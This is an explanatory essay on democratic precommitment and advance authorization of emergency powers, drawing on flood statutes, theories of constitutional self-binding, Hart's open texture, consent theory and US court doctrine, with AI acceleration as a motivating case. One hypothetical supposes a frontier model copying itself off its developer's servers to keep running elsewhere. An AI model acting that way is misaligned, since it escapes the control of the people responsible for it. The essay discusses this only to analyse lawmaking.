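# Democratic precommitment and the advance authorization of conditional decisions

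## What an advance authorization is and why speed makes one attractive

An advance authorization is a public rule, adopted beforehand, that lets named officials take stated actions if a stated condition occurs. Disaster laws are the most familiar kind. A legislature decides before a flood what a mayor may do during one. Legislatures have written similar rules for wars and epidemics. Such rules have also come up in disputes over who may shut down an advanced AI system, and on what authority, since the US government issued an order against two models of the AI company Anthropic in June 2026.

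An advance authorization is a form of precommitment, a decision made now to limit or fix what one can do later. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within hearing of the Sirens. In an advance authorization, a whole political community makes the decision. Because an official who must act within hours cannot consult the public first, the public decides beforehand who may do what, and for how long, if a particular event happens.

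### The six parts

An invented statute for a river town lets the mayor order everyone in a mapped flood zone to leave, and close the roads into it, if the state hydrologist forecasts that the river will pass six metres at the town bridge within 24 hours. The mayor may not clear streets outside the zone or seize property. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the town council votes to extend it. Any resident may challenge the order in court, and within 60 days the mayor must give the council a public account of what happened.

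| Part | What it settles | In the flood law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that must occur first | A forecast of six metres at the bridge within 24 hours |
| Certifier | Who declares that it has occurred | The state hydrologist |
| Permitted actions | What officials may then do | Order evacuation, close roads |
| Limits | What they still may not do | No clearing of other streets, no seizure of property |
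| Duration | When the powers end | After 72 hours, unless the council extends them |
| Review | Who checks the decision, and how | A court challenge and a public report to the council |

Real statutes fill these places differently, some of them loosely. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3111*, from 2005, lets a mayor or a county judge (in Texas, the head of a county's government) order people out of a "stricken or threatened area" if that official considers it necessary to preserve life or deal with the disaster. The bill requires no gauge reading or hydrologist's finding, and the official who judges that the condition has occurred also acts on it. Under the Texas Government Code's *Mandatory Evacuation* (2019) section, the same official may also authorize reasonable force to remove people who stay behind.

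Because the trigger is so loose, most of the restraint has to come from time limits and review. In opinion *KP-0393*, the Texas Attorney General explains that a county judge may declare a local disaster alone, but that the commissioners court, the county's governing body, may stop the declaration from running past seven days. After the seven days, the judge needs the commissioners' consent to declare a new disaster over the same circumstances. The Texas Government Code's *Declaration of State of Disaster* section limits a governor's declaration to 30 days but lets the governor renew it, so the outside check is the legislature's power to end the state of disaster by law at any time.

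### Rules that forbid and rules that permit

Advance rules can restrict officials or empower them, and people often confuse the two uses. A constitution that bars the government from postponing an election during an emergency takes away something officials might otherwise do under pressure. The flood law instead gives the mayor a power she lacks on an ordinary day. The ropes on Ulysses restrained him, so he is an awkward model for a statute meant to let somebody act.

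People who want a rule that forbids action fear that frightened or ambitious officials will do too much, while those who want a rule that permits it fear that officials will act too late, or in time but without authority. If a forbidding rule is too broad, it can leave a government unable to respond to a danger its drafters didn't foresee. A permitting rule that is too broad gives officials a power nobody meant them to have.

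Most emergency statutes contain some of each. The flood law lets the mayor evacuate the mapped zone and forbids her to evacuate anywhere else. Because the law uses "may", a mayor who reads the forecast and trusts the new levee can decide not to evacuate the zone. If it used "must", the town would have decided on the evacuation in advance, and the mayor would only carry it out.

### What "legitimate" means

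An advance authorization is meant to make a later, faster decision legitimate. Philosophers have defined legitimacy in many ways. Here, a decision is legitimate if citizens have reason to accept it as made with their authority, even if they dislike it.

A decision can be good or legitimate without being both. Suppose the river crests at five metres, so the evacuation was needless, and people who lost two days' wages resent it. They can still see that the mayor applied a rule their representatives debated in public, that she relied on a forecast she did not make herself, and that they may take her to court. Now suppose the mayor of a town with no such law forces everyone out on her own judgment and saves two hundred lives. She was right, and the town may well be grateful, but its people had never given her authority to remove them from their homes.

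Legality is also a separate matter. If the legislature had slipped the flood clause into a budget bill at midnight, an order under it would be lawful, but residents would have little reason to regard the order as theirs. A poll after the event can't settle whether they have such a reason, because the definition depends on the reasons people have, not on their mood that week. Most of the philosophical dispute is about how much reason an earlier vote provides, especially for an event the voters did not foresee.

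### The case from speed

In the flood case, the water arrives in a day, but a legislature normally needs months to pass a law. Without a prior rule, whoever has control at the time will decide what to do. Some legislatures have passed emergency laws within days, but a law passed that way loses much of what makes a legislature's consent valuable: hearings, amendments, and time for opponents to find flaws. A town that legislates in a dry year can keep these steps and still have a rule ready when the flood comes.

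MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend this reasoning from single emergencies to a whole period of history. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems, by their estimate, is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. AI growth has little effect on the combined total while the AI share is small, but once that share rivals the human one, the total starts to grow at something like the AI rate. They conclude that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They think such an "intelligence explosion" is more likely than not this century and say it may well begin within a decade.

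They compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925 to show what this would mean for government. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that the administration would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

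If everything sped up equally, only the dates would change. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people and institutions do not speed up along with technology. They compare the result to a century of invention at the normal pace in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Legally required timetables are part of what slows institutions down. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give 15 days' public notice.

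MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of these problems can wait until advanced AI can help governments decide, but argue that others cannot. Some dangers may arrive before the AI that could manage them. New institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and better advice would not necessarily shorten that by much. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of all of it, and could agree now to share, but once one of them had won the race, it would no longer have that reason to share.

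These reasons support different kinds of rule. The bargain between rivals is a forbidding rule, since it restrains whoever wins. The pair's proposal to limit claims on resources in space, which would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, is also a forbidding rule. Only the point about slow institutions bears on permitting rules, because it implies that an official who needs a new power quickly will not get it in time. A reader can accept the whole forecast and still want only the restraints, because the case for granting powers also assumes that officials without them would fail to act or would act unlawfully.

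### How fast AI is moving, and how fast laws are

MacAskill and Moorhouse were forecasting. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a measurement of one part of the process after a small team had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems).

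The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

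The pace of legislation is easier to document. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) calculated how long laws took under the European Union's ordinary procedure, in which the Parliament and the member governments must agree on a text. In the term that ended in 2024, laws agreed at first reading took 17 months on average, and those that went to a second reading took 39 months. At METR's central estimate, 17 months would contain as much AI progress as 34 months at the earlier rate, and 39 months would contain as much as six and a half years. With the low figure of 1.4, the 34 months would fall to about 24. If technology in general advanced at ten times its normal pace, as in the compressed century, 17 months would contain about 14 years of change at the normal pace.

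The pace may also increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's result to estimate how much researchers' effective labour must have grown. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.) A model's capability depends on computing power and on the efficiency of its algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally and computing power grows as before, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at a very uncertain estimate of tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.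 If better models multiply that labour further, the acceleration will compound, while the legislature will still take 17 months.

Anthropic already has a conditional rule tied to this speed. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Early in November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had, and in an amended securities filing of November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its expectations for future models. The company sets the threshold, decides whether it has been met, and can rewrite the policy. No public adopted the policy, so it cannot supply the kind of consent that an advance authorization is meant to provide.

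### The view that institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute that rapid progress in AI models will bring rapid change in society. They call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will hold back the transformation of society more than any shortage of capability. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks, and patients won't see the benefit until somebody reforms the testing. Narayanan and Kapoor laid the groundwork for this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

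They also question how far results like METR's generalize. Most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks with checkable answers, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier systems attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. New results that METR published on November 20, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), also suggest such a gap. Models kept gaining quickly on checkable tasks, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

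This is a good answer to the claim that all of society will change in a few years. It also weakens the case for emergency powers over matters such as employment or medical practice, where effects must pass through slow organizations and ordinary legislation has time to follow. It is less effective against the flood argument. Towns have evacuation laws because a river can rise overnight, before the council can act, even if rivers usually rise slowly. Similarly, a stolen dangerous model, or a model that breaks into outside computers, could cause harm without hospitals or employers first reorganizing. The case for an advance authorization therefore depends on the shortest plausible interval between warning and harm, which neither METR's rate nor the history of slow adoption measures.

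Rules written for a fast-moving field also go out of date quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that many developments of their compressed decade were not close to foreseeable, even for someone trying hard. Familiar quantities change too. By the estimate they use, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. If a legislature set its trigger at a fixed amount of training computation, two years later a developer could build an equally capable model with about a ninth of that amount and never set it off.

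## Whether a democracy can bind itself in advance

A legislature that writes an emergency rule expects later officials, and often later legislatures, to follow it. Philosophers and legal theorists have long disputed whether a democracy can commit itself like this and still govern itself. They have mostly argued about constitutions, which are hard to change and mainly restrain governments. An emergency statute usually permits action, and an ordinary majority can repeal it, so not all the objections to constitutional self-binding apply to it.

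### The Ulysses model

In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to keep him there however much he begs. When he hears the song, he begs to be released, but the crew keeps rowing.

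The political philosopher János Kis explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009) why Ulysses's plan works. While clear-headed, Ulysses foresees that temptation will overpower his judgment, so he arranges a restraint and puts other people in charge of it. He identifies with the decision he made while calm and would disown the one he would make under the spell. The crew follow an exact order and decide nothing themselves, so he keeps control of himself even while he is helpless. If he had let them choose when to untie him, he would have handed that control to them.

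In the seventeenth century, Spinoza used the story of Ulysses to explain how a king can live under law. He wrote that kings instruct their judges to apply established law even against a royal command. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by the social theorist Jon Elster, quotes the passage. Friedrich Hayek later described a constitution as an appeal from the people drunk to the people sober.

Elster had given the model its modern form in 1979, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. That book is mainly about individuals who know their will is weak and plan around it, but Elster tentatively extended the idea to electorates, suggesting that periodic elections could be "the electorate's method of binding itself". Voters who cannot dismiss their representatives as soon as they get annoyed with them have some protection against their own impulses. Rothwell's dissertation, *Ulysses Rebound* (2025), takes Elster's line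 as its starting point.

### Rules that make a decision possible

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Stephen Holmes (1988) asks why a nation that rests its laws on consent should live under a framework that people ratified two centuries ago and made hard to change. He answers that some constraints give people abilities they would otherwise lack. A minimum wage law, for example, may raise a worker's pay by stopping the worker from agreeing to less. Holmes writes that "collective self-binding can be an instrument of collective self-rule" (quoted in Consani 2015, *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy*).

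His argument is most persuasive when applied to procedures. Millions of people cannot decide anything together until they have settled who votes, how to count the votes and when debate ends. If they reopened those questions every time, the losers could contest every result. A decision can therefore count as the people's only if the procedures are fixed, even though fixed procedures look like a limit on the people.

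Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, does not think Ulysses is a good model for democratic self-binding, because Ulysses was already the captain of an obedient crew when he gave his order. A scattered population with no rules for deciding has no captain, and it cannot adopt majority rule by majority vote, because it would need the rule in order to count the vote. Holmes's own example of successful self-binding is a government that can borrow at lower interest because it has made a credible commitment to repay its debts. Its leaders gain from limiting their own choices, for a reason that involves neither panic nor temptation.

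His argument about procedures gives a town a reason to settle before a flood who will make decisions during it. Otherwise residents may face conflicting orders from the mayor and the police chief, with no agreed way to choose between them. The argument gives much less guidance on which powers the chosen person should have.

### Disagreement and other people's judgment

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron became the leading critic of this approach in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). He first distinguishes choosing a voting procedure, which leaves every outcome open, from precommitment, which rules out an outcome, as Ulysses did. Holmes may therefore have shown that a democracy needs settled procedures, but not that it may put particular policies or rights beyond the reach of a later majority.

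Waldron answers the possible objection that majorities sometimes panic by arguing that panics are short. A compulsory delay before the final vote would deal with them and leave the majority free afterwards, without a court that can strike down laws.

Waldron then contrasts Ulysses, who under the spell wants something he would disown an hour later, with citizens who vote to change an old rule. These citizens usually disagree with their predecessors in good faith, and the predecessors disagreed among themselves. Suppose a constitution forbids postponing elections, and in the third year of an invasion, with half the country occupied, the parliament votes to postpone one. Its members may be frightened, or they may have learned something about war that the drafters did not know. Waldron sees no reason to treat the drafters' majority as the true will of the people and the later majority as a lapse.

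Finally, he argues that judges are unlike Ulysses's crew. Ulysses gave an order so exact that the crew needed no judgment to carry it out. Constitutions contain abstract phrases about liberty and equality, and judges have to decide what these mean in cases that divide the public. The judges are making their own decisions, so the people no longer control the restraint as Ulysses controlled his.

These steps rest on a view of citizens that Waldron sets out in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, where he writes that calling someone a bearer of rights expresses some confidence in that person's moral judgment. He therefore finds it odd to give people rights out of respect for their judgment and then deny them a vote on what those rights are.

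In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay he adapted from a lecture at Oxford in November 2025, the political economist Krzysztof Pelc raises a similar problem with his students by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer's story they can tell because the goddess Circe has described the danger beforehand, Ulysses gives his order before the singing starts, and everyone can see when the ship is past the island. Citizens have no one like Circe to guide them, so in the invaded country, the members who want to postpone the election and the judges who forbid it can each claim to be the sober party.

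Consani tests both theories on extreme cases. Consani argues that because Holmes judges constraints by their results, he would have to call a monarchy democratic if it protected everyone's rights and welfare, and that Waldron, who puts participation first, would have to call it democratic when a majority votes to strip a minority of its rights.

Kis accepts the differences Waldron finds between Ulysses and a democracy but denies that they settle the matter. If they did, they would count against elected legislatures too. Representatives are a tiny share of the population, they may disagree with most of it, and they take no binding instructions from voters. Rousseau concluded that a people with representatives is not free. Waldron thinks representative government is compatible with self-government, so he needs to explain how citizens can hand decisions to people who use their own judgment.

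Kis replaces two parts of the Ulysses model. First, he compares decision procedures rather than a calm mind with a bewitched one. People who disagree about every answer can still agree that one procedure is more likely to produce correct answers. A voter among millions has almost no chance of changing a result and so has little reason to study a complicated issue, while a representative has time, staff and a vote that may matter. Second, he relies on control after decisions are made rather than exact instructions in advance. Citizens can vote their representatives out, and a legislature can overturn a court's ruling by amending the constitution.

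This argument works well for legislatures but is less convincing for courts, because Kis wants amendments to be difficult and rare, which leaves the public little control. He adds that judges, unlike politicians, need not defer to mistaken voters to keep their jobs, and that a single person can bring a case even when her group is too weak to win an election. These are good reasons to expect courts to make better decisions about individual rights, but they do not make those decisions the public's own.

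### Who does the binding

Elster later gave up much of his 1979 suggestion. In *Ulysses Unbound* he called the claim about elections a mistake, since no electorate had ever set up elections to restrain itself. He had also come to doubt that constitutions are acts of self-binding, because they may bind other people or may lack the power to bind anyone.

In *Ulises revisitado*, a Spanish version of an essay on the same theme, Elster credits part of this change in his view to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that people in politics never try to restrain themselves, only others. Elster thinks the remark is too extreme but closer to the truth than his old view. The French constituent assembly, for example, was meeting at Versailles in the summer of 1789 when Louis XVI massed troops around the town. Its constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within about 59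 kilometres of the legislature without its consent, and he had no say in the rule.

Elster also imagines an assembly in which 51 percent favour strong property rights but expect to lose their majority soon. They write those rights into the constitution and require a two-thirds vote to remove them. The majority has used its last months in power to defeat its opponents in advance, although the assembly as a whole appears to have limited itself.

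He doubts whether constitutions can bind a society at all, because hardly anything outside a society can hold it to its commitments, apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. An individual, by contrast, can hand the keys to a friend or lock money away at a bank. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats this as a question about power, namely why a popular president would obey a constitutional limit that stands in the way of what he wants.

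Despite Elster's criticism, some cases still count as self-binding. In 1989 and 1990, for example, the Hungarian assembly created a constitutional court that could strike down parliament's own laws. But Elster warns that people bind themselves against sudden passions more readily than against lasting ones. In Bulgaria, for instance, the Turkish minority needed strong protection, but the 1991 constitution protected minorities less than any other new constitution in Eastern Europe because most of its drafters shared the public's hostility.

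Rothwell thinks Elster drew the wrong lesson because both of his doubts assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed. She argues that whether someone is committed is often outside that person's control. If she is right, a constitution could commit citizens who never chose it, and "binding others" would no longer be a contradiction. Her argument helps clarify the concept of commitment but is less useful to anyone drafting an emergency law. A resident whom the mayor orders out of her house wants to know what gives him the authority, and she will not be satisfied to hear that she is committed whether or not she chose to be.

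### The living and the dead

Even a rule that everyone alive agrees to can later bind people who were not yet born. In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not dispose of it for the next. As *Constitutional Government and Public Debt* (2025) describes, he concluded that no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law, and that every law should expire after about 19 years, his estimate of the length of a generation. In *Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine similarly called the wish to govern from beyond the grave a form of tyranny. He was answering Edmund Burke, who had defended an English parliament's promise in 1689 to bind posterity for ever.

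In his February 1790 reply to Jefferson, Madison feared that a government that expired on a fixed date would lose public respect and might leave a gap with no government. He also argued that the dead leave benefits as well as burdens. If one generation borrows to repel an invader, the next enjoys the independence and can fairly help repay the debt. He thought that people who could repeal a law but do not may count as having tacitly agreed to it. Without tacit consent, he argued, nobody could explain why a young person reaching adulthood is subject to majority rule, which she never voted for.

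Jefferson had already considered repeal in his letter and thought it a poor substitute for an expiry date, because the people cannot easily assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions capture legislatures. A bad law can stay in force for years simply because repealing it takes effort.

A few states tried a middle course. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 provided for a council, elected every seven years, to review the constitution and propose amendments. Poland's constitution of 1791 called for a special assembly to revise it every 25 years, but the constitution lasted only two years.

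### When the rule permits and a majority can repeal it

Much of this dispute does not apply to rules that an ordinary majority can repeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* entry imagines a ruler, Regina, who may not legislate on religion. If Regina can lift the ban whenever she likes, it is doubtful that the ban limits her. Similarly, a legislature that can repeal its flood law next week has not bound itself. It has given the mayor a power and set limits on her, which involves no paradox because one body is giving orders to another.

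Waldron's argument from disagreement therefore has little force here, because a later majority that thinks the flood law foolish can repeal it without having to prove that its own judgment is sound. Most of the objection to rule by dead generations also no longer applies, though Jefferson's point that repeal takes effort still does. Officeholders can still use a permission that nobody has reviewed for thirty years, and Madison's argument from tacit consent is weak if few legislators remember that the law exists.

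Easy repeal also avoids a danger that Elster associates with strict self-binding, which is that it can keep a government from responding to an emergency it did not foresee. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, George Mason said that he hated paper money but would not forbid the legislature to issue it. He said he could not foresee every emergency, and that the Revolutionary War might have been impossible to fight under such a ban.

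The objection about other people's judgment becomes stronger when a law gives an official permission to act, because the official has to decide whether to use it. Ulysses's crew had only to leave the ropes alone and row. The flood law, with its exact trigger and limits, is fairly close to the Ulysses model, while the looser Texas statutes are much further from it. The more a law depends on words like "necessary", the more the decision is made by the official rather than the legislature that passed the law.

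Seip's remark also applies to permissions. Suppose a state law lets the mayor breach a levee and flood the farms across the river to save the town. If the town's representatives outvoted the farmers' representatives to pass it, calling the law the community's promise to itself would hide whom it harms. The farmers' representatives could not repeal the law because they lack the ordinary majority needed to do so.

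A vote does not make every permission democratic. Waldron objects that an undemocratic policy remains just as undemocratic when people vote for it. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) defends precommitment theories against this objection, partly by working out conditions that constitutional rights must meet to count as democratic. Permissions need a similar test. If a flood law let a mayor jail council members who opposed her order, no majority for the law, however large, would make that power democratic.

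### When repeal comes too late

Kis's answer to the problem of judgment was control after the event, which is reasonable for most of what government does. A bad tax law can do harm for two years, and then voters can replace the people who passed it. But an emergency may be over before anyone can use that control.

Suppose the hydrologist's forecast reaches the mayor on a Monday morning and she issues a 72-hour evacuation order at noon. By Tuesday the zone is empty. Even if the state legislature repealed the law at eight on Wednesday evening, it would shorten the order by only 16 hours. Most legislatures could not act that quickly, since they normally need months to pass a law. If the mayor had breached the levee on Monday instead, repeal would not save any of the fields.

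In some countries an ordinary majority may not be enough to repeal an emergency power. The US Congress can grant one by simple majority with the president's signature, but if the president vetoes a repeal, Congress needs two thirds of each house to override the veto. The statute is then about as hard to remove as the property rights in Elster's imagined constitution, even though no one meant to entrench it.

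The power to repeal therefore matters most before the emergency. If a flood law has been in force through two elections, and opponents have campaigned against it and lost, the mayor can fairly say that the public had its chance to withdraw the authority it gives her. That claim is much weaker if the legislature passed the law only about a month before the flood. Once an order is in force, residents need something faster than repeal, such as a judge who can hear them the same day.

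Repeal can also come too quickly. On the second day of an evacuation, with the river still rising, shopkeepers who are losing money may press legislators to cancel the order. A legislature that gives in would be abandoning its commitment under the kind of pressure the commitment was meant to resist. Elster notes that many constitutions forbid amendments during a state of emergency. A legislature might similarly try to protect its flood law by banning repeal while an evacuation order is in force. But an ordinary majority could repeal the ban along with the law, so only a constitutional provision could hold. Waldron could then fairly ask why the legislators who passed the law in a dry year deserve more trust than those watching the river.

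## Whether consent to a rule covers cases nobody foresaw

Suppose the flood law is still in force when the river rises during an epidemic. The hydrologist forecasts six metres, so the mayor may order 4,000 people out of the mapped zone. The only shelters are school gyms, where the infection would spread quickly. The law's conditions are met, but the legislators who passed it had pictured a few uncomfortable nights on camp beds. Nobody asked residents whether they would accept an evacuation that might kill more people than the flood. They agreed that the mayor could clear the zone if the river was going to pass six metres, but it is unclear whether their consent covers this case.

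Better drafting would take care of epidemics, now that someone has thought of them. It would not take care of the next surprise.

### Ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim

The standard explanation of the problem comes from *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart thought that people who make rules for the future do not know what combinations of circumstances will arise, and therefore have not fully decided what they want.

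H. L. A. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Its makers were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and decided that quiet mattered more than letting those in. Then a child turns up with an electric toy car. The rule-makers have not decided whether quiet also matters more than the child's fun, because the question never came up. Whoever rules on the toy car has to choose, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

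This is a bigger problem for consent than vague wording. If the rule-makers had a settled view about toy cars and expressed it badly, a judge could try to recover that view, but on Hart's account they may never have had one.

A drafter could try to prevent the later choice by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, but that definition would keep out electric wheelchairs. Hart objects that a fixed definition settles future questions "in the dark". Bix's *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991) points out that Hart counted some looseness in rules as an advantage, because it lets people apply a rule sensibly to problems its drafters did not foresee.

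Hart thought some rules were more exposed to unforeseen cases than others. Killing is so serious that few other facts change our view of it, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to describe. A legislature can therefore ban it outright. What counts as a "fair rate" for a railway or a "safe system" of work depends on many more facts, so legislatures often state a general standard and leave a specialist body to fill in the details after hearing evidence. Rules on emergency powers over a new technology are more like the fair-rate standard than the ban on killing.

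### Four accounts of what the public agreed to

Suppose a legislature hears testimony that a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, might copy itself out of its developer's servers and keep running elsewhere. It passes a law saying that if a frontier model is running on computers its developer does not control, the technology secretary may order their operators to delete it. At the time, every model the public can download freely is too weak to qualify. Two years later a foreign company publishes one that does qualify, and within a month thousands of businesses and universities have copies. The developer gave the model away, so it has not escaped, but it is running on computers the developer does not control. The secretary, who fears that criminals will use it to break into banks, orders everyone in the country to delete it.

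If consent covers whatever the rule's words cover, the secretary has authority for the order. There is a good democratic reason to consider only the words, since the text is the one thing that legislators with different hopes and fears all approved, and citizens could read it and campaign against it. But the same words also cover a hospital that licenses a frontier model from a domestic developer and runs it on its own machines. Nobody at the hearings wanted the secretary to be able to delete the hospital's copy. If only the words count, the public has consented to that too, because a drafter chose the word "control" without thinking about licences.

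An appeal to **purpose** protects the hospital, which supervises its copy. It helps less with the downloadable model, because the answer depends on how broadly one describes the purpose. If the legislature wanted to stop models that were acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them, the order is unauthorized, because the people running this model chose to run it. If it wanted to keep dangerous models away from people whom nobody supervises, the order is at least partly authorized. If it wanted to protect the public from dangerous AI, the secretary could delete models that had never left their developers' servers, and the trigger would be pointless. Whoever describes the purpose therefore decides the case, and officials have an obvious reason to describe it broadly. Some legislators, however, may have voted for the law only because its trigger looked narrow. US governments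 have similarly stretched a 2001 war authorization to cover "associated forces", which its text does not mention.

Others would limit consent to the cases people had in mind. On that view the order fails, because every legislator was picturing an escape. The philosopher Tom Dougherty gives an argument for such a view in his chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle*. He argues that being able to decide whether you consent is worth little unless you can also decide what you consent to, so your consent should cover only what you intend to permit. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, likewise hold that consent is a mental attitude and can exist even if nobody else hears of it.

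Dougherty ultimately rejects the principle. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates the main objection with a host who lends a friend a summer house and says "Please, bring your dog!" The host believes the dog is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador. The friend may surely bring it, even if the host privately wanted no Labradors there. One could plausibly reply that the host intended to allow the friend's dog, whatever its breed, but this brings back the question of how general the intention was. A legislature also has several hundred members, who imagine different cases. If its consent covers only what all of them imagined, an emergency law will fail in any emergency with a new feature.

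The remaining option is to ask what the legislators would have accepted if someone had described the downloadable model to them before the vote. Economic theory gives some reason to think people can answer such questions. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Maskin and Tirole argue that difficulty foreseeing or describing events need not prevent people from writing the best possible contract, provided they can estimate the probabilities of their possible gains and losses. By analogy, legislators who had never imagined a downloadable frontier model might still have known how much damage to banks would justify a mass deletion. But that assumes they had already weighed banks against universities, and Hart's point was that people often have not made such comparisons.

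Legislators also rarely answer such questions with a plain yes or no. Asked about the downloadable model, they might have demanded an exemption for universities, or compensation for businesses that had built products on it. They would then have passed a different law, and nobody can say which. Relatives have to guess in a similar way when a living will does not mention the patient's illness. Even a correct guess is not permission, just as a neighbour who would have lent you her car can still complain that you took it without asking.

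### Gathering evidence and asking again

Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, proposes that what consent covers depends on the evidence about how to interpret it, including evidence that the person relying on the consent has a duty to seek. Conventions, past dealings and knowledge of the other person all count, and none automatically overrides the others. How much evidence a person needs depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be. A guest who is unsure what the host has agreed to can call and ask.

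The duty to ask is useful because it separates cases that fit the rule's wording equally well. If a model is copying itself from server to server, the secretary has no time to consult anyone. But the downloadable model had been spreading for a month, so the secretary could at least have asked the legislature what it wanted. A secretary who did not ask has a much weaker claim to be acting on the public's consent.

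Woodard objects that the theory is hard to use in real disputes because people must first agree on what evidence both sides should reasonably accept, which is often what they are arguing about. She also suspects that it confuses what someone consented to with whether it was all right to act on what looked like consent. The difference matters for officials. A secretary who misreads the law in good faith may deserve no punishment, but the university should still be free to download the model again.

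### How American courts treat new uses of old laws

Judges face the same question when an official claims a new power under an old statute. One response in US law is the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from delegating its core lawmaking power. In 1935 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down a law that let officials ban shipments of petroleum products. Since then, the Court has upheld nearly every broad grant of power.

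The major questions doctrine limits how judges read statutes. If officials claim an extraordinary power on the basis of uncertain wording, they must show that Congress clearly authorized it. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that authority to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" did not allow a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. In 2023 it held that authority to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not allow the government to cancel $430 billion of debt. Congress may be able to grant such powers, but it has to do so openly.

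The most important recent case about an emergency law is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. It concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act allows him to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, among other actions. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He imposed tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent for a time.

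The Court held, by six votes to three, that the Act authorizes no tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Act lists nine verbs, none of which refers to taxes or duties. The government could not find any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. The Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. No earlier president had used the Act for tariffs in almost half a century. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it says so and adds limits. One law, for example, caps the tariff's rate at 15 percent and its duration at 150 days.

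The six justices disagreed about what else was needed. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency laws, because those laws are meant to give officials discretion in emergencies nobody foresaw. Roberts answered by quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only three justices joined this part of the opinion, though a majority had rejected the same argument in the student debt case.

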